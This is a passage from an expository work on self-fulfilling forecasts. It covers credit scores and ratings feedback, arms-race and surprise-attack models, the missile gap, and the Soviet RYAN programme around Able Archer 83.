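*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) isolates the effect of the credit score itself without changing anyone's score. When a person applies for credit, the lender's check of their file, called an inquiry, can lower their score. A scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. So someone whose second inquiry falls just outside that window gets a lower score than someone whose second inquiry falls just inside it, although their credit reports are otherwise alike.

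An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their files, a large response to a small change in score, but did not change among people with clean records. Duarte and Fonseca calculate that at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and default in the first group is self-fulfilling. This is behavioural feedback in a system already in use. The comparison alone does not show whether higher rates, refusals or lower credit limits caused the additional defaults.

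Duarte and Fonseca also show that a scoring company's incentives depend on how it measures success. A company that wants accurate forecasts has reason to limit the defaults its scores cause, but one that wants to separate defaulters from everyone else does not, because those defaults improve its results on that measure.

Two hypothetical groups of equal size illustrate the conflict. Without feedback, 20 per cent of the low-scoring group and 10 per cent of the high-scoring group default. With feedback, the low-scoring group's default rate rises to 23 per cent. The scoring company predicts both groups' rates correctly with and without feedback.

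| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, low scores | 20% | 23% |
| Default rate, high scores | 10% | 10% |
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.598 | 0.618 |

Squared error gets worse because outcomes are harder to predict when their rate is closer to 50 per cent. The AUC improves because the two groups now differ more, as in the radiotherapy example.

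Other researchers have looked for changes in ratings that did not reflect changes in borrowers' finances. Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth used a March 2020 regulatory change that altered ratings in an online lending marketplace. Default rates responded to the new ratings even though the underlying records were the same, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2017 study in which Mark Garmaise and Gabriel Natividad found that people's finances grew progressively worse after a negative shock to their credit rating.

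### Deleting bad records

If bad credit records help cause default, a government might try to prevent defaults by deleting them. In February 2012, Chile's Congress passed a law that removed records of past defaults from the information available to lenders. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues studied the results in a paper first circulated as *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*.

Lenders could no longer tell former defaulters from people who resembled them but had always repaid. The former defaulters borrowed more, but the others reduced their borrowing by a larger amount, so total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent. The fall was concentrated among people with good records who looked most like defaulters, typically those with lower incomes who did not own homes. Liberman and colleagues estimate that deletion reduced overall welfare under a variety of assumptions about how lenders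 set prices. The borrowing figures do not show whether deletion made former defaulters more likely to repay.

*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* gives a general reason to expect that small price changes mostly redistribute money between borrowers. When a change in data moves prices slightly, individual borrowers gain or lose in proportion to the price change, but the loss to society as a whole grows with the square of the price change.

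### Ratings that push companies into default

Companies face the same loop when a lower credit rating raises their borrowing costs. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models a firm whose interest payments rise as its rating falls. Its owners keep paying as long as the firm is worth more to them operating than bankrupt. The rating agency aims only to be accurate, so it gives each rating to firms whose chance of default lies within a set range.

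If the agency becomes stricter, the firm pays more interest, and its owners default at a higher level of cash flow. Default is then more likely, which justifies the stricter rating. There may be several combinations of rating policy and default decision that are consistent with each other. Manso calls the two extremes the soft equilibrium, where ratings are high, interest is low and default is unlikely, and the tough equilibrium, where the reverse is true. The ratings are equally accurate in both, so checking forecasts against outcomes would not reveal that a more lenient policy would have been just as accurate.

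In one of Manso's numerical examples, the firm's cash flow tends to return to an average of 1 a year. It pays 0.75 a year in interest with a good rating and 1.3 with a bad one, so its average cash flow covers only the lower payment. Bankruptcy would destroy a fifth of the firm's value. Expected losses from bankruptcy are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10 per cent of the firm's value in the tough one. The model has only one equilibrium if the interest payment is fixed, or if cash flow drifts without returning to an average.

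When there are several equilibria, a small shock can eliminate the soft one. The firm then falls straight to the tough equilibrium, and its rating drops several grades at once or it defaults immediately. Competition between rating agencies can have a similar effect. When a contract uses the lower of two ratings, only the tough equilibrium survives, because an agency that becomes stricter can raise the risk of default enough to make its softer rival's ratings wrong. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 20 used the lowest rating and 22 the highest.

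Manso suggests that agencies should consider a firm's survival as well as the accuracy of their ratings. A small fee, paid by the rated firm for as long as it stays solvent, would give them a reason to do so, but a large one could tempt them to inflate ratings. The case for soft ratings depends on the model's assumption that bankruptcy is the only source of waste. If owners could choose bad investments, tough ratings might do some good.

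Some contracts make this loop explicit through a rating trigger, a clause that raises the interest rate or demands early repayment if a rating falls far enough. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5 per cent of firms reported having them. Enron, an American energy company, had several when agencies cut its rating below investment grade on 28 November 2001. It filed for bankruptcy four days later. Enron's accounts were fraudulent and the company was already in serious trouble, so the triggers may have hastened its collapse but were not the only cause.

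Days afterwards, the rating agency Standard and Poor's explained why it did not usually count triggers when setting ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso replies that two otherwise identical firms will default at different times if only one has triggers, so ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate. Standard and Poor's corrected its position in 2004. Moody's began testing whether firms could survive if their triggers went off. Manso warns that downgrading every firm that fails such a test could cause unnecessary defaults, because some of those firms would have survived with a high rating.

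Laboratory evidence suggests that the loop can also benefit a firm. In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu had people act as investors in markets with and without a rating agency. When ratings could affect firms' prospects, they worked mainly by changing what investors expected other investors to do. Inflated ratings helped investors coordinate and tended to improve results.

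### Why feedback is easier to measure in credit

Researchers can measure feedback in lending partly because lenders can vary their terms at random without risking much on any one loan. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) uses a nationwide trial in Mexico that randomised interest rates and minimum payments for new borrowers. *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) uses a similar experiment by a large online lender.

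Loan outcomes are also plentiful and arrive quickly. Karlan and Zinman's lender had roughly 520 loans go into collection, most of them with four-month terms, whereas the study of Chicago's heat list had only nine arrests for shootings to analyse. A government that forecasts attacks has few cases to study and cannot randomise its response.

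## Models of how fear of an attack can lead to one

Because data on attacks is so scarce, scholars have used models to work out when forecasting an attack could help cause one. Many of these models start from the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states, unlike householders, can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw a threat of invasion. He argued that Germany faced no such risk, because a naval victory would not bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

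Jervis compares the problem to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but those who doubt that the others will stay go after a rabbit instead, and voicing the doubt makes the others more likely to leave too.

The fear depends mostly on what a hunter or a state would lose by cooperating with someone who does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria bordered strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs at the first sign of trouble. An ambiguous warning is therefore more likely to provoke a vulnerable government to act than a secure one.

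Planners can also overlook the cooperative outcome. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It discussed what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, but Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

### Spirals and deterrence

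*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two ways that misjudging an adversary can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to prevent war, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how firmly other states will resist, and those states' offers of compromise encourage the mistake. The First World War inspired the spiral model and the Second World War inspired the deterrence model, though Jervis doubts that either war fits its model well.

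The two models imply opposite responses to a warning. If the adversary is afraid, visible preparations may provoke the attack, but if it is looking for an easy victory, a lack of preparations may invite one. Jervis argues that people who disagree about the models are really disagreeing about the other state's intentions. Those intentions can stay uncertain even after the archives open, and historians still dispute whether Britain judged Germany correctly before 1914.

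Officials often assume that their own preparations cannot alarm anyone. Richard Perle, who later became an American assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful, he said, the only cost would be wasted money. But the build-up could also frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into arming. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China knew it had nothing to fear and would stay out of the war. China intervened, and American leaders took this as proof of its constant hostility.

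Jervis concludes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. The conclusion is tentative, partly because scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships and so know little about how accurately states at peace perceive one another.

A growing exchange of threats does not show that fear caused a war. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor. But Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. In Jervis's view, the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed.

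Jervis finds it hard to see how a nuclear world war could start unless at least one side decided that war was inevitable and that striking first was better than striking second. Whether war is inevitable depends on what each side expects the other to do, so believing that war is coming can bring it about. He calls this "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". Leaders would have to be far more certain of war than President Kennedy was even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy put the chance at no more than 50 per cent, and he seems to have meant any armed conflict rather than a nuclear one. Jervis adds that an exaggerated fear of losing control may do some good by making leaders less willing to start a crisis.

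Houghton (2009) argues in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations* that scholars' theories can have similar effects. In Houghton's view, the theory that democracies do not fight each other is partly self-fulfilling, and so is the theory that trade prevents war. The "clash of civilizations" thesis has so far tended to defeat itself, but Houghton thinks it could become self-fulfilling.

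### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the best-known pair:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much cost and fatigue slow each state's buildup. The grievances g and h lead a state to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

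Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the level for the first state as

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

The balance is stable only if ab exceeds kl, that is, if restraint outweighs reaction. If a, b, g and h all equal 1 and k and l equal 0.8, each side's arms settle at 1.8/0.36, or 5.

Suppose each state's intelligence service uses a model that overstates the other state's arms by 30 per cent. Each state then reacts to 1.3 times the true figure, so k and l are effectively 1.04. Their product is greater than 1, so both arsenals grow without limit.

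| Overstatement by both sides | Effective k and l | Level at which arms settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 30% | 1.04 | None |

If only one side overstates by 30 per cent, the arms race still levels off, but both arsenals end up more than twice as large as they would be without the error, at 12.1 for the side that makes it and 10.7 for the other.

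The mistaken estimate can also come true. Suppose both sides have 5 and each begins to overstate the other's total by 30 per cent, believing it to be 6.5. If time is measured in years, both reach 6.5 about 15 months later. Anyone who compared the original estimate with the later figure might conclude that the estimate had been slightly early, when it had helped to cause the growth.

Like the condition for stable retraining, Richardson's condition requires each round of reactions to be smaller than the last. But unlike retraining, which corrects a forecast against new data, Richardson's equations have no step that corrects an estimate. If each side overestimates the other's arms by 20 per cent, both settle at 25 while still believing the other has 30.

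Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The annual increase grew by about £0.73 million for every extra £1 million in the total, as expected in an unstable arms race. The fit was very close, but Richardson had only four data points and assumed that both alliances had the same coefficients.

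Smith points out that spending could grow in this way even if rivals did not react to each other, for example because of pressure from each country's arms industry. Later studies have found little evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 fitted better than most, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

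A runaway arms race does not have to end in war. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. His model contains no decision to attack, and the political scientist James Fearon observes that its states react automatically. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

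In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asks whether people who stop to think can still frighten each other into war. His analysis, first circulated in 1958, begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

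A simple game models the choice. Each number is the value one state places on an outcome, and the other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other holds back | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

Suppose two states each value peace at 4, striking while the other holds back at 3, both striking at 1, and being struck while holding back at 0. Let p be the probability that the other state will strike. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. The two are equal when p is one half, so striking is the better choice once a state thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If being struck while holding back were much worse, at −3 instead of 0, holding back would be worth 4 − 7p and the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. Making forces less vulnerable to a first strike raises the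 threshold again.

In this game, each state strikes if it is sure the other will and holds back if it is sure the other will hold back, so a shared forecast of either war or peace would come true.

Schelling assumed that rational players who both prefer peace, and know that they do, will choose it. He then added a known risk that each might attack anyway, through irrationality or a mistake. In this model, fear of the other's fear either leaves the risk unchanged or makes an attack certain, rather than multiplying the risk as Schelling had expected. If the risk is 10 per cent on each side, it is below the 50 per cent threshold for striking, so neither state chooses to strike. Each can work out that the other has reached the same conclusion, so the risk stays at 10 per cent. If one state's risk were 60 per cent, the other would strike at once, and the first, foreseeing this, would strike too.

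The gradual spiral returns when the players depend on an imperfect warning system. The system may miss a real attack, or it may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, and the government may then "retaliate" by mistake. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will rationally require less evidence before it responds. This causes more false alarms, which make the government more dangerous to its rival, so the rival also lowers its standard of evidence.

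Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances rise from 2 to 3 per cent, then to 3.5, and settle at 4. If each side added nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, the chances would settle at 20 per cent. Schelling showed that such a process settles only if the product of the two reactions is below one, which is the same kind of condition as Richardson's. Here, however, each government makes the best choice it can, given how the other has set its system.

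Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will require in an emergency. He suggested that a state might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

### What one alarm is worth

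If attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack at any given check (the prior probability) is 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 100 of the system's alarms will be real.

In a million checks, there will be 100 attacks, and the system will detect 99 of them. It will also give 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so any one alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. This is far below both thresholds in the game, and a government that understood the calculation would not strike on the alarm alone.

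The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the prior probability of an attack. If that prior is 1 in 100, a million checks with the same equipment will produce 9,900 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so an alarm now has a 50 per cent chance of being real. A prior of about 1 in 400 is enough for an alarm to meet the more vulnerable state's threshold of 20 per cent.

A strategic forecast can therefore make a later false alarm more dangerous. Suppose officials wrongly believe, perhaps because of a computer model like the one the Soviet Union used in the 1980s, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 10,000. They will then think an alarm is as likely to be real as false, when it is 99 per cent likely to be false. The forecast has brought the officials' own side to the point of striking first, without any change in the adversary's behaviour or the warning system.

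A government whose forces can survive an attack can take longer to decide whether to use them. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that such forces would help prevent wars started by an accident or a false alarm.

### How slight doubt can spread

In Schelling's model, each player knew exactly how likely the other was to attack irrationally. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that even a very small doubt about each other's preferences can make an arms race between governments certain.

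In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. A government that builds pays a cost, c, which only it knows. If it builds alone, it also gains a small advantage, μ. If it refrains while the other builds, it suffers a loss, d, which is larger than any possible cost. A government that thinks the other will build with probability p should build if its cost is below

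pd + (1 − p)μ

Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.08, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A government with a cost below 0.08 will build regardless of what the other does, and the chance of facing such a government is 1 per cent. A government with a slightly higher cost will build to guard against that 1 per cent, which raises the chance to 2.2 per cent. Governments with somewhat higher costs will then build too, and the chance rises to 3.8, 5.7 and 8 per cent, reaching 100 per cent by the fifteenth step. The steps are stages of reasoning, so no time has to pass and neither government has to do anything provocative. Both governments build, although each was 99 per cent likely to prefer that neither did.

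The doubt spreads to every government if, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs at or below c is at least c/d. If few governments have low costs, the doubt can stop spreading before it reaches them all. The race would also no longer be inevitable if everybody knew one government's preferences.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talks could help, even though nothing prevents a government from lying. In their solution, governments with fairly low costs of arming take a hawkish line. All others sound conciliatory, including the few determined aggressors that will build weapons regardless. Two hawks recognise that neither is a determined aggressor, so both refrain from building. A hawk and a dove both build. Two doves refrain unless one is a determined aggressor. If determined aggressors are rare enough, talks reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

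Hitler was such an aggressor. In 1935, he agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but later abandoned the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström add that talks cannot solve the problem of an imperfect warning system, and that their result does not apply when striking first brings a large advantage.

Baliga and Sjöström's later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), analyzes a bargaining game in which aggression by one side provokes aggression by the other if conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression makes the other more cautious, as the deterrence model would predict.

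### The missile gap

American forecasts of Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s offer a test of these models. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians, including Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

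The fear was partly that a surprise attack would destroy American bombers on the ground. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to deter war. Others thought the danger was exaggerated, and Wohlstetter quoted the diplomat George Kennan as calling American concern about surprise attack obsessive.

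By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the American estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. The feared missile gap did not exist, and the United States was ahead.

The buildup that followed resembles Richardson's model. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, along with other types. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 and then expanded its long-range force, which outnumbered the American one by about 1970. An exaggerated forecast may therefore have helped create a real threat a decade later.

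The forecast of a missile gap produced behavioural feedback only if it enlarged the American programme and Soviet leaders ordered more missiles as a result. The order of events does not establish this. The United States had begun its main missile programmes before the alarming estimates appeared, and the Kennedy administration continued to expand the force after it knew there was no gap. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build more missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

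In 1974, Wohlstetter challenged the wider claim that the United States habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. He compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had often been too low. He also argued that inflation-adjusted American spending on strategic weapons had fallen, whereas an arms race should have driven it up.

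His figures are strong evidence against the idea that fear always inflates estimates. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the two countries were reacting to each other, because a forecast that leaves out the rival's response to one's own build-up may be too low. The fall in American spending is harder to reconcile with Richardson's equations, in which a larger Soviet force should have raised American spending.

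### The warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion

The deterrence model suggests that governments should sometimes publicise a forecast of an attack to try to prevent the attack. The United States and Britain tried this before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. From late 2021, they published intelligence about Russian troop movements and plans, including an alleged plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. They also threatened severe sanctions.

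A week before Russia invaded Ukraine, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the United Nations Security Council that he would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong, and that he would gladly accept the resulting criticism. His remarks illustrated Handel's paradox, in which a warning that helps prevent an attack looks like a false alarm.

The forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine came true, but there is little reason to think that the forecast caused the invasion. Russia had already gathered a large invasion force when the main public warnings began, and President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The warnings therefore gave Russia no reason to expect an attack that it had to forestall. Some critics argue that NATO's earlier expansion had provoked Russia, but that dispute is about decades of policy, not the forecast.

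The warnings may have helped in other ways, by making false pretexts less believable and by giving allies time to prepare sanctions. But in late January, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. A public forecast of attack can harm the threatened country whether or not the attack comes.

Russia's leaders appear to have expected a quick victory. The deterrence model centres on this mistake, in which an aggressor underestimates the resistance it will meet. The published intelligence showed them that the United States knew about their plan, but did not persuade them that the plan would fail.

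## Operation RYAN: the Soviet computer model that forecast nuclear attack

From 1979, the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model to judge whether the Soviet Union was becoming weak enough to tempt the United States to attack. In 1981, Soviet leaders also ordered intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that an attack was coming. Both efforts were called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" and "sudden nuclear missile attack". The United States was not planning a surprise attack, so any warning from RYAN would have been false. But the Soviet response to such a warning could have alarmed NATO into taking precautions, which might then have looked to the KGB like preparations for an attack.

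### A score for Soviet strength

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The American government declassified the report in 2015 but removed the names of its sources on the model, so nobody outside the government can check this part of its account.

According to the Board, the KGB built the model in the mid-1970s to track the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political strength. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not assess this balance without a computer. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget,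 the workforce and currency reserves.

The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

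The Board also recorded an unnamed source's claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of its score falling below 40. But it found no sign that anyone had tied the model to a military plan, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score. It could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, though it suspected that a numerical score appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

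The model may have helped to start the search for signs of attack. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) describes a KGB estimate from early 1981, made with a computer program, that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. That May, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and announced the search. But Fischer found the search's origins unclear. Other possible causes include President Reagan's hostile rhetoric, American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory, and memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

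### From weakness to danger

The model scored Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. KGB analysts used the score to forecast an attack by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. If the American economy grew while the Soviet economy stagnated, the score would fall and the supposed danger would rise, even if nobody in Washington had considered a war. The model could therefore have measured Soviet decline accurately while overstating the risk of attack.

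Some evidence already weighed against the assumption, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union. The KGB also had no way to learn from the model's mistakes. A lender can discover that a supposedly risky borrower repays, but the KGB had no record of what happened when the Soviet score fell below 40. If no attack came, officials could credit their own vigilance instead of doubting the model.

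Soviet leaders had reason to feel vulnerable. The Board cites American simulations that approximated the model and suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. In late 1983, NATO began to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Their range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet planners believed it was 2,500 kilometres, which would put the city within reach and cut Soviet warning time to about eight minutes.

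NATO deployed the new missiles partly in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe. Because the score compared the two sides, Soviet weapons that provoked a larger American build-up could have lowered the Soviet Union's score. An analyst who took the drop as a sign of American aggression would have missed that Soviet weapons had helped cause it.

### The search for signs

KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some developing countries received their first instructions in November 1981, according to Fischer. In February 1983, headquarters sent London and other stations in NATO countries a standing order to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. The order required a report every two weeks, even from officers who had found nothing. The KGB had never demanded such "negative" reports before.

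The KGB had no agent who could supply the best evidence, a copy of a decision to attack, so its officers had to look for visible side effects of preparing for war. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that include a November 1984 KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. The indicators cover politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to watch for unusually full car parks at the White House, officials who abruptly left dinners, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and special handling of important documents at the US National Archives.

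Some of these signs reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself prepare for war. Others dated from a time when countries needed weeks to mobilise. A third of American strategic nuclear forces were always on alert and could have attacked without preparations such as slaughtering cattle.

The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could at least partly cover 226 of the indicators. The published files do not show how much weight each one carried or how many would have amounted to a warning. If, for example, each of the 226 had a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual in any peacetime month, about 11 would look unusual each month on average. Analysts who did not know this normal level could mistake it for preparation for war.

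The KGB even counted NATO's defences against surprise attack as possible evidence of aggression. NATO had a "crisis management" system for detecting a Warsaw Pact attack in time to resist it. Soviet and East German intelligence had agents at NATO headquarters and knew the system in detail, but, as Schaefer and colleagues describe, they decided NATO could also use it to prepare an attack. When a NATO document called for better crisis communications, KGB headquarters told the London station that this was another significant sign of preparations for a nuclear strike. This was a small-scale security dilemma, in which one side took each improvement in the other's warning system as a sign of attack.

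### How the reports fed the fear

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described RYAN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers reported alarming information that they doubted, and headquarters became alarmed and asked for more. The Board described the same cycle, using examples from the London station that it had learned about at least partly from Gordievsky.

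The feedback loop began when headquarters in Moscow demanded reports. None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed an attack was close, and in 1983 two of them told the head of the station that headquarters was mistaken. They also thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

Information then reached Moscow without its context. In March 1984, the head of the station told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England that housed American missiles. The story came from a British newspaper, but the station sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. KGB reports did not usually identify their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that this one repeated a newspaper. If five stations had each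 forwarded the same story, headquarters might have counted it as five separate signs of danger.

Headquarters rewarded such reports. When the London station passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, Moscow praised it as especially interesting. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that the Politburo's daily briefing books drew on RYAN reports. The leaders' concern then led headquarters to ask for more reports.

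This was measurement feedback, like the extra crime that Captain Deployment's patrols recorded. Headquarters also made a process mistake by treating the flow of reports as evidence about NATO when its own orders had helped produce it.

Moscow had limited control over the loop. The London station often missed its fortnightly deadline, and headquarters had to remind it repeatedly. The newspaper cable and the praise for the blood-donor story date from March 1984, so they are evidence of how the loop worked but not of what Soviet leaders believed during the most dangerous weeks of the previous autumn.

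### Able Archer 83

The greater risk was that fear of an attack would lead Soviet forces to act and American forces to respond, since a loop confined to paperwork could not start a war. This may have come closest to happening in November 1983, when relations between the superpowers were at their worst in about 20 years. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

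From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the scenario, in which fighting spread from the Middle East to Europe, Soviet troops invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually launched an all-out nuclear attack on the Warsaw Pact.

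The 1983 exercise used new procedures and message formats, and simulated the move from normal readiness through successive stages of alert. Soviet planners had long expected that an attack might begin under cover of an exercise. They had themselves used exercises in 1968 to help conceal the movement of Soviet troops into Czechoslovakia.

It is less clear how much real military activity took place alongside the exercise. The Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Gordon Barrass, who had served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, objected that the Board had not investigated this claim and gave no dates. His objection appears in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), an exchange of letters with the researcher Nate Jones.

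On 8 or 9 November, according to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe reporting an alert at American bases. There was no such alert. He recalled that the telegrams implied that one possible explanation was that the countdown to a nuclear first strike had begun.

Soviet air forces had already begun to prepare. The Board found that from 4 to 10 November they suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. The Soviet Union also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

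The National Security Archive (2025), an American research group that campaigns for the release of government records, has published further evidence from Soviet communications intercepted by the United States. They showed that the alert of the 4th Air Army in Poland "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". According to press summaries of the documents, which the Archive has collected, fighter-bomber divisions loaded nuclear bombs onto one squadron in each regiment and kept the aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness. A squadron at Neuruppin in East Germany asked to leave off its electronic jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. American analysts concluded that it was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before.

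### The American alert that Perroots advised against

Leonard Perroots was the senior intelligence officer at the headquarters of the US Air Forces in Europe. In a 1989 letter published by the National Security Archive, he recalled telling his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in response to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots advised him to wait and watch, and Minter did not order an alert.

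Minter did not raise readiness, on Perroots's advice. If he had, the KGB's false report of an alert at American bases would have become true. Soviet intelligence was looking for such an alert and would probably have noticed it. Soviet commanders might then have armed more aircraft, which would have given Minter a stronger reason to prepare for an attack. A false alarm could thus have produced behavioural feedback on both sides.

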